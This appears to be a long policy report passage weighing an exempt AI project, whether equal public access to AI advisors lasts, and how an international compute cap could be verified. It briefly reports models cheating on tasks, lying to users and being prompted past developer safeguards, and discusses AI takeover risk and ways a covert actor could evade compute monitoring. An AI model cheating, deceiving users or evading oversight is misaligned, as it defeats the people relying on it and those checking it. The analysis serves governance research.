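Supporters of an exempt project reply that somebody has to find out how to build advanced AI safely, and that a ban without exceptions leaves nowhere to do it. In the Forethought note, MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the most desirable of the feasible proposals. He does not assume that an official project would be safe, and he lists bureaucratic incompetence leading to an AI takeover among its drawbacks. A halt is also risky because if it collapsed, as the AI Futures Project fears, the race would resume without anyone having tested a safer design at scale.

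Scher and colleagues doubt that more capable systems would help soon enough. Many developers hope to have AI do much of the alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be dangerous before they had solved it. Aguirre makes a similar point with a story in which a fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader leaves instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors, who has no particular reason to care about ferns.

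Safety research could continue under the MIRI draft, because researchers could still study existing models, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still prompt current models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent, and that models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Researchers can work on these problems without more powerful systems, so they would not run out of work quickly.

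But the draft's conditions for ending the halt are harder to meet than they look. They may include years of success in the alignment field. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable systems, when people could not recover from a mistake. If they are right, success with today's models would be weak evidence about those systems, and the halt could end only if someone produced a convincing theory or took the risk of a first attempt. The draft allows for that attempt, since another possible condition is a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

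Aguirre is less attached to the principle than his caps suggest. In another note, he says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path* and its joint laboratory, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

Given the risk of losing control of AI, it makes sense to begin without an exempt project. The most useful early research concerns models that already exist, and a project created at the start would have little to guide it when it built models above the limit. An exempt project would be easier to justify if, after several years without a race, researchers could reliably make a 2026 model refuse what its developers wanted it to refuse. If they still could not, studying a larger model would be unlikely to show them how.

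## Whether equal access lasts when some may build better systems

A government could avoid the dispute over limits by guaranteeing everyone a good advisor without restricting private systems. That would be enough if the guarantee kept its value as private systems improved, which depends mostly on what people use the advice for.

### Advice that works alone and advice that has to win

A diabetic runner who asks how much insulin to take before a race needs a correct answer, and hers still works if a billionaire's private system gives him a slightly better one. Similarly, a pupil who understands fractions doesn't lose that understanding when a richer pupil gets a better tutor. For uses like these, it matters a great deal how good the public advisor is, and hardly at all how much better the best private system is.

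A tenant and her landlord can't both win a dispute over her deposit. In litigation, securities trading, elections and computer security, one side's gain is largely the other's loss, so each side cares how its advice compares with its opponent's. Some uses belong in both groups, because the pupil who understands fractions may also be competing for a place at a selective school.

Chess provides a way to put numbers on such contests. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the expected result depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. Let D be the private margin, K − B, measured in rating points. The side with the private system then wins an expected share of

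P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Lead in rating points (D) | Share of contests the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A public advisor rated 1,500 would lose 91% of its contests against a private one rated 1,900, and it would still lose 91% if both improved by 1,000 points. That improvement would make the diabetic runner much better off but leave the tenant's position unchanged.

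The strength of each side's case also affects who wins a dispute. Suppose the tenant's case is better by 150 points. With equal advisors, she wins about 70% of the time, but if the landlord's advisor is 200 points better than hers, she wins about 43%. Small leads also matter more to people who compete often. A trading firm with a 64% chance of winning each contest has a more than 99% chance of winning a majority of a hundred independent ones.

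The formula may exaggerate the problem where a best answer exists. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly never loses, even to a cleverer opponent. If most lease disputes are like this, a rising public baseline would eventually give the tenant all the help that any advisor could. Trading and computer intrusion probably leave more room for a better advisor to gain an advantage. Nobody has rated advisors in real lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much room most contests leave.

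### What would keep a baseline stable

In contests, a baseline is stable if people who rely on it can expect to remain competitive year after year. Under the formula, this means the lead, D, must stay below some limit. For example, if a society wanted the weaker side to win at least 40% of otherwise equal contests, D could not exceed about 70 points.

The lead must also not feed on itself. Suppose each point of lead speeds up the leader's own research by k points a year, while everyone else recovers c points a year for each point they trail, by copying methods or hiring away staff. Then the lead changes at the rate

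dD/dt = (k − c) × D.

If c is larger than k, the lead shrinks. If k exceeds c by 0.7, the lead doubles every year. A 100-point lead then becomes 200 points after one year and 400 after two, and the leader's share of wins rises from 64% to 76% to 91%. A government that had accepted the original 100-point lead would have little time to reverse that decision.

A contest can favour one side even when neither has a better AI system. Suppose an attacker wants to break into any one of 100 hospitals. If each hospital uses the same advisor as the attacker and keeps him out 99% of the time, he still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. To cut that to 1%, each hospital would have to succeed about 99.99% of the time. Equal access therefore protects people only where defending every target takes fewer resources than attacking.

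### How far behind the public is

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. This gap is the closest thing to a measured bound on D because it shows how quickly other developers reproduce what the leaders sell. It also shows how good a model people would still have if the leaders stopped selling to them.

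The gap sounds smaller in months than in points. Epoch AI compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap, so comparing these two models proves little. Index points are also not Elo points, and nobody knows how often a model eight points ahead would win a lawsuit.

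In later measurements, some of them collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed closed ones by around half a year in particular fields. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks.

| What the test measured | Who ran it | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
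|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in cybersecurity had been longer, at 6 to 10 months, for the earlier open models that AISI tested. The measured gap is therefore months long and does not seem to be widening rapidly. But these tests compare open models only with closed models that testers could access. They leave out models that developers keep to themselves, which are the part of the private margin that no customer can buy.

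### What developers kept back in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the full cybersecurity abilities of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has a good reason for the limit, since the same abilities would help criminals. But Fortune also reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so a commercial supplier is deciding which organisations get the best protection.

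OpenAI kept another model entirely internal. On 8 September 2026, it published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), it used a model that it called "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many more results from the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counted 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems, and said that OpenAI was working to release the model but had given no date.

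Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that in late November the public had the papers but still could not use the model. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers after experts found a significant error, and only about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer could check. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland still expected most of them to be correct or fixable.

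OpenAI began using the model on 1 September, at least three months before anyone else. A person relying on open-weight models would have been about seven months behind OpenAI's staff if those models stayed four months behind the released ones.

The Navier–Stokes proof also shows how such a margin works in a contest. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It launched its own attempt and had a proof about 88 hours later. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had been putting into Codex, and says he got no answer. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied using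 their data or ideas.

This was not a clean test of one model against another, because OpenAI spent far more on computing and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, may have had better tools than an ordinary customer. But a customer who competes with the company that runs his advisor cannot check what the company does with his questions, even when it behaves well. An equally good advisor from a different company would help him more than a better one from his rival.

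Withholding a result can fail quickly. In late October OpenAI announced a step towards another of the prize problems, concerning the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. In November a committee of physicists published the computer-checkable code but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported. Within hours, according to a hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups were using AI agents to write and publish similar explanations. The post also argued that the result did not count towards the prize problem as the problem's authors had defined it.

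### Whether a lead feeds on itself

Open models lagged closed ones by three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. That is roughly what we would expect if c, the rate at which others catch up, about equalled k, the research advantage of being ahead. If k had been much larger, open models would have fallen steadily further behind.

The lags measured in 2026 come mostly from a market in which the leaders sold what they built within months, so these lags can't show what would happen if the leaders sold less. Followers learn partly from the leaders' published models, for example by training on their answers. A developer that keeps its best model private takes away that source and so lowers c, just when a stronger model may be raising k.

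Developers can also report how much of their AI research their own models carry out, but that share does not determine k. If models wrote nearly all of a laboratory's code while its progress depended on a fixed number of chips for experiments, its lead would hardly compound. If the models instead chose better experiments, they could speed up the rest of the research while doing a much smaller share of the work. Estimating k requires knowing how much longer the same advance would have taken without the models.

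On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that this work resembles the mathematical optimisation used to make AI models more capable, so progress may speed up in the coming months. It also says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and concludes that nobody knows whether it will.

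Uncertainty about k makes it hard to choose a policy now because one mistake may be harder to correct than the other. A cap adopted when k is small delays useful systems for little benefit, but legislators can repeal it. If k is large and nobody has prepared a cap, the company they would need to restrain may already have the best legal, political and technical advice in the world. The nine-month rule for models used in AI research would reduce k directly.

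### When attackers and defenders share a model

Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before every user has received the update. Anyone who studies the change can work out the flaw and attack people still running the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published but unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

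A better advisor would have done little for the defenders in this case, because Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws. They needed to deliver the fixes sooner, or keep them secret until delivery. This is strong evidence against relying on equal access after a flaw is fixed but before the fix is delivered. It is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody has found yet, because defenders can search their own code for those first.

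People in the industry disagree about the overall balance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's own experience with GLM-5.2 supports Delangue's view, but the company employs specialists who could set up an unfamiliar model in the middle of an attack, and few hospitals have such staff.

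The conditions for stability conflict here. A short lag between closed and open models keeps the private margin small, which is good for the tenant, but it also gives criminals a capable model sooner. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. If open models trail by six months, and hospitals and power companies get the best closed model on its first day, they have six months to find and fix the security flaws that open models will soon expose.

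That is the best argument for what OpenAI did with Astra, and it requires unequal access. The arrangement would be fairer if a public body chose the defenders and small hospitals were among them. In this one field, giving the right defenders a temporary lead probably protects the public better than equal access does.

### What a better persuader is worth

Elections depend heavily on persuasion, and experiments have compared AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something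 unrelated. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not learn which kind of partner they had. Afterwards they rated the policy again.

The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

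| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters wrote about 54 words a message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

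The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

The fourth experiment gave each participant £1 to keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence a person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

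The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on giving. Participants were also paid volunteers, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to spend 14 minutes talking about politics.

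These experiments compared an AI with people, and they show that a campaign without an AI persuader would be at a disadvantage against one with it, which is a reason for a high public baseline. They did not measure how much advantage a better AI would have over a slightly worse one. The best evidence on that is an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 76,977 people.

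They estimated that training a model with ten times the compute would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that advantage faded as quickly as the AI's effect did in the later study, about 0.2 points would remain after some months. Very close elections are decided by smaller margins, but this is small compared with the advantage of having a good AI at all. The newest models tested were from early 2025, and a much more capable model might find methods that these did not.

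How developers adapted a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A cap on training compute would therefore do little to prevent this gain, since a campaign could achieve it with good data and a small open model. The methods that most increased persuasion also made the models less accurate.

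The later paper also applies the operator problem to elections. If both campaigns use the same company's model, the company can decide which positions the model will argue for, even if the campaigns have equal access. The participants in these experiments had no advisor of their own to check the persuader's claims as they heard them. If voters had one, the public baseline might help them most when others are trying to persuade them.

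### The same model and more computing

Even if everyone has access to the same model, someone who can afford to run it more often gets better results, for example by having it write 12 replies and picking the best one.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a web summary of research on hacking ability, measures a model by the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 when researchers reran its failed tasks with a larger budget of 10 million tokens, or word fragments. The summary also reports that recent models have doubled this measure every 5.7 months. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress, more than the six or seven months by which open models trail in the same field. Rerunning only the failed tasks may inflate the result a little, but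 the gain is too large to dismiss.

Buying more attempts can raise the chance that a model solves a problem. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts give 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem may do so every time. The user must also be able to recognise the right answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a hacker can see whether an attack works, so buying more attempts helps a lot in those fields. It helps less when a tenant needs a letter to her landlord, because she has to judge for herself which draft is best.

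OpenAI's mathematics work shows how much the cost of using a single model can vary. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took computing equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes and estimated the cost in millions of dollars. If every agent worked throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time. A university could afford the average result but, even with access to the model, probably couldn't have afforded the Navier–Stokes attempt, which mattered most.

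A government could ration the computing used to run the model as well as guarantee access to it, but rations would be easy to pool. If everyone could ask 100 hard questions a day, a company with 10,000 employees could ask a million, while a tenant would still have 100. A limit on each organisation would have to deal with subsidiaries and contractors. Aguirre's proposed limit on the speed of a single system would affect only the very largest users. A cap on training may even make extra computing more valuable, because companies that can't build a better model will spend the money on running the permitted one.

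### A public service that is also a legal ceiling

Canada has tried something similar in medicine. Each province runs a public plan that pays for necessary care, and some provinces have banned private insurance for the same services. British Columbia's law bars doctors from charging patients for insured services and from working in the public and private systems at the same time, and it bars people from buying private insurance for those services, according to Health Canada's *Statement from the Minister of Health* (2022). A patient there who faces a long wait for an operation can't lawfully pay a doctor enrolled in the plan to do it sooner.

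Courts have divided over such bans. In *Chaoulli v Quebec* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on private insurance by four votes to three. The majority held that the ban violated Quebec's charter of rights, given how long patients had to wait. The judges split three to three on whether it also violated the Canadian Charter, which applies nationwide, so the ruling did not settle the question for other provinces. Quebec then allowed private insurance for a short list of operations, including hip and knee replacements.

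A private surgical clinic in Vancouver and several patients challenged British Columbia's restrictions in the Cambie case and lost, first at trial and then on appeal in July 2022. The majority in the appeal court accepted that the law deprives some patients of their rights to life and security of the person, but held that it does so in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. Law360 Canada's *B.C. Appeal Court decision not 'slam dunk' for public health care* quotes the majority on people who face an increased risk of death while they wait: "We do not minimize the seriousness of that issue."

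A third judge reached the same result for different reasons. According to Torys' *B.C. Court of Appeal upholds legislation preventing parallel private healthcare services* (2022), the judge found that the harm to individual patients may be grossly disproportionate, but that the benefit to society of preserving the public system justified it. In April 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal.

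The case shows that a democracy can make a public service the legal maximum, and courts may uphold this while admitting that it harms some people. An AI cap would probably draw similar claimants, such as a patient whose illness a forbidden model might have diagnosed, and the same disagreement over whether a benefit to everyone can justify a serious loss to one person.

Beyond that, the comparison is weak. British Columbia protects its public system partly because doctors are scarce, and a surgeon treating private patients is unavailable to public ones. A company's use of an AI model doesn't limit a tenant's use of another copy unless the two compete for the same chips. An operation, like the runner's insulin advice, is also valuable mostly regardless of what other people get, so Canada's experience provides no evidence about contests in which one side's better service makes the other side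 lose.

The Canadian laws restrict what people may buy but don't limit the quality of medicine, so surgeons everywhere can keep inventing better operations and the public plan can adopt them. A cap on AI would limit quality in both the public and private systems. Canadians who don't want to wait can fly to another country and pay for surgery there. If only one country capped AI, a company there could get around the limit without anyone travelling, by renting a better model from abroad.

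## How a limit on compute could be checked

If several countries adopted the same cap, companies could no longer get around it by renting a better model from abroad. Each government would then need to know whether the others were obeying.

Most proposals would check a limit on compute by monitoring chips, which are harder to hide than training methods or datasets. A very large training run needs thousands of machines, a building and a power supply, while a method or dataset can be carried across a border on a memory stick. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as detectable, measurable and excludable, meaning that a government can deny people access to it. The supply is also concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

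Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material and watching the sites, and they separately look for secret facilities. A similar procedure for AI would have four steps.

1. Count the chips that factories have made and sold to each country.
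2. Locate them.
3. Have each government declare its data centres and the number of chips in each.
4. Check what the chips in each declared data centre compute.

Suppose sales records show that a country has received a million H100 chips, and it declares 980,000 in 40 data centres. Some of the other 20,000 may have broken or gone abroad, but all 20,000 together could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than five months, so inspectors would want to find them. The first three steps expose a gap like this, but they cannot show whether one of the 40 declared data centres is secretly training a model above the limit. The fourth step is meant to check that.

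### Methods sorted by the access they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by what they require. A government can use five of them on its own: satellite and other remote images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the inspected country's consent. The last two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, need rules about how manufacturers design them.

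In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish devices built into AI chips from devices placed elsewhere in a data centre. They think engineers could design and install the separate devices in perhaps several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take years to reach enough data centres and might need the help of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival government would have to take the new features on trust.

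| Method | Permission needed | What it can show | What the verifier learns | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Where big sites are | Routine in nuclear monitoring |
| Power monitoring | None for grid data; consent for meters on site | Roughly how much a site computes | Total activity, but not its purpose | Coarse; a trial is testing its accuracy |
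| Sales, customs and payment records | None for a government's own records | Where chips went | Who bought them | In use for arms exports |
| Location reports from chips | Agreement on chip design | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's general location | Needs further development |
| Network taps | Consent to install them | Whether a site's later account matches its traffic | Codes that conceal the traffic itself | Pilot hardware |
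| Recomputing a sample | Consent and a secure room | Whether the declared work really happened | A verdict, if nothing leaks | Pilot hardware |
| Inspections | Consent | Chip numbers, wiring and staff accounts | Possibly trade or military secrets | Established in other fields |

### What an outsider can see

Satellites can pick out specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off. Analysts can estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

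What counts as large depends on the limit. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a run at the Forethought plan's limit of 10^27 FLOP on the 100,000 chips assumed earlier would draw 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 megawatts. Many ordinary factories use more than that, so outside observers are unlikely to be able to enforce the lower limit by themselves.

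They might miss the bigger run too if its owner spread it across a hundred small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency. A determined government could also conceal some of the heat and electricity use.

The people working on a covert project are harder to conceal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information brings in. Three of them shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Rewards might also work against a covert project. Suppose it employs 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 500 chance per year of telling a foreign government. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 86%. A state would choose loyal staff and isolate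 them, which would lower this chance by an amount outsiders could not measure.

### Finding the missing chips

Exporting countries can track chips after a sale. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks arms deals before and after shipment to see that the goods reach the approved buyer and stay there. Customs officials could do the same for AI chips, and banks could flag unusual purchases. The resulting records would be weakest for old chips and chips that a country makes itself.

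A trusted server could also help to verify a chip's location. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 400 kilometres of the server. That is enough to distinguish most countries without revealing the building. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and answers from another machine.

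According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A seeks declarations and monitoring devices for about 99% of the world's AI compute. This is a target for an agreement that nobody has signed. It roughly fits the plan's estimate, mentioned earlier, that inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips.

Whether 99% is enough depends on the kind of limit. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the missing 1% would equal about two million H100s. If their owner could link them all, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks and the MIRI limit in 21 minutes. An agreement that must prevent every run above a fixed size would then fail.

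Plan A's agreement only needs to keep a cheating project far behind lawful developers. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while lawful developers use about 100 million for research, or 200 times as many. If progress depends mostly on compute, the covert project falls further behind every year. This is a reasonable argument for Plan A, but it doesn't support the MIRI draft, which relies on lawful developers not advancing.

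### Checking the work inside a declared site

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, explains how two hostile governments might check each other's data centres without trusting each other's chips. The method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers attach a *network tap*, a device that copies traffic, to the cables joining a group of AI chips to the outside world.
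2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a *hash*, a short code computed from the data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same code, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code or find different data that produces it.
3. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data into a sealed room at the data centre.
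5. Three sets of computers, which the operator, the verifier and a third party trust respectively, rerun the declared work. If they all agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The operator will worry that the verifier's tap is secretly sending out more than hashes. A glass splitter therefore gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator recomputes the hashes to check that they match. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

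Rerunning AI work exactly is difficult because computers round off as they add, so a different order of addition can change the result slightly. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly from such records, but the program is an early version and not built for speed.

The operator also has the most to lose from a leak in the sealed room, because the sampled data would include real conversations, perhaps including a tenant's question about her lease. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep hidden signals from a data centre's AI servers below about 1,000 bits a second, but not at zero. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years, but leaking the tenant's question would take a few seconds, and so might leaking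 the idea behind a new training method. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection for the sealed room, where even a few leaked bits might matter.

The Oxford paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) sets out a similar system for hashing everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. It does not cover undeclared sites, so governments would still need to search for missing chips. Harack and colleagues suggest producing the hashes with the "confidential computing" features that some AI chips already have, and checking them in a neutral data centre that the parties build together. Their approach could start sooner, but governments would have to trust the chip maker's security.

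Inspectors would have to confirm that the taps cover every cable and that nobody has changed the wiring. They could also interview staff and count the machines. Inspectors probably couldn't recognise an unlawful training run just by visiting, as Wasil and colleagues point out, unless the chips kept a log of their activity.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of its initial price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The estimate assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the traffic from user requests, a ratio that nobody outside the companies seems to have measured. Taps on the much faster connections inside the building would be harder. Cankaya's target for the whole system, including the sealed room and guards, is below 10% of the price of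 the hardware and ideally below 1%, but nobody has built the system yet.

### How much work to recompute

Suppose the verifier recomputes 1% of workloads, chosen at random, and a violation is spread over *m* of them. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − 0.99^m.

| Workloads in the violation (m) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

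The calculation assumes that each workload is equally likely to be selected and that the operator finalizes the records before learning which workloads the verifier will pick. It also assumes that every violating workload appears in the records, so it doesn't cover workloads run at a hidden site. Finally, it assumes that recomputing a violating workload always exposes it. If recomputing did so only half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%.

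The verifier can also check a fixed number of workloads instead of a fixed percentage. If 1% of workloads break the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% do, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. These numbers are about the same for a site with a million workloads as for one with a billion.

Cankaya illustrates this with 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. Each check uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing the data. Using 100 chips for the proofs would allow about 11,000 checks a day, enough to cover one request in 1.6 million. If every check passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

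That would still leave room for 4.8 million forbidden requests. The result is reassuring about a large training run, which would have to avoid selection day after day. But a single request for how to make a pathogen has only a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being selected, so sampling is almost worthless against it. Sampling therefore suits a cap on training much better than a ban on particular uses. The figures for the computing required come from an experiment on a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the proofs, if the number of chips keeps growing as it did in that experiment.

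False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. A recomputation may fail because somebody cheated, or because of a software bug or a cosmic ray that altered one bit. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million failed, inspectors would face a few false alarms every day. Investigating each as a possible treaty violation would wreck the agreement, but a government that routinely blamed its failures on faulty equipment might get away with cheating. The parties would have to measure the normal failure rate before the system went live and agree on how to investigate anything above it.

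### Telling training from ordinary use

A successful recomputation shows that a site did the work it declared, but not that the work was lawful. The same chips can switch between training a model and answering customers within the same day.

The simplest rule would let monitored sites run only approved models with approved software. The computers in the sealed room could check this automatically. A ban on training would need further checks, though, because training changes a model and a developer might store the changes separately.

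Governments could also limit the size of each computing job. An answer to a user depends on a fixed model and a fairly short input, while each step of a training run depends on all the steps before it. If every output had to be reproducible from an approved model and at most a million word fragments of input, a run that trained on a trillion fragments would exceed the limit a million times over. It is not yet clear whether a developer could split a training run into pieces that each looked like ordinary use, or how to set the limit for products that process video and need much larger inputs.

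Plan A would also remove the fast network that connects racks of chips. Suppose the remaining connection carried 10 megabytes a second for each rack, which might be enough for text conversations. Sending one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would then take 28 hours, and ordinary training sends an update after every step. But researchers have trained smaller models with compressed and less frequent updates. A rough extrapolation from their figures suggests that the restriction would make training ten times slower. Training would have to be a thousand times slower for the monitored chips to be less useful to a cheat than the hidden ones. Nobody has published a test of these methods across thousands of racks, so the slowdown could be much larger.

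### Auditing what companies report

A government that limits only its own companies has an easier task because it can demand their records. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap on capability research relies on audits of such records. An auditor could compare a company's chips, their electricity use and the jobs in its logs. For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 203 million, about 6% are missing.

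If the company spent all the missing time on capability research, its real share would be 21% when it reported 15%. That would be a serious breach but still far below the two-thirds or so in Larsen and Dean's illustration of current spending. The same 6% would make an audit useless for enforcing a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 6,000 chips could reach it in five days. Mistakes in sorting jobs into categories, the difficulty noted earlier, could easily exceed 6%. (The 6% is an illustration, not a measured error rate.)

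Electricity readings could show whether the logs were roughly complete. But an audit that estimated compute from power use with a 10% error could not detect a 6% gap in the logs.

### The first trials

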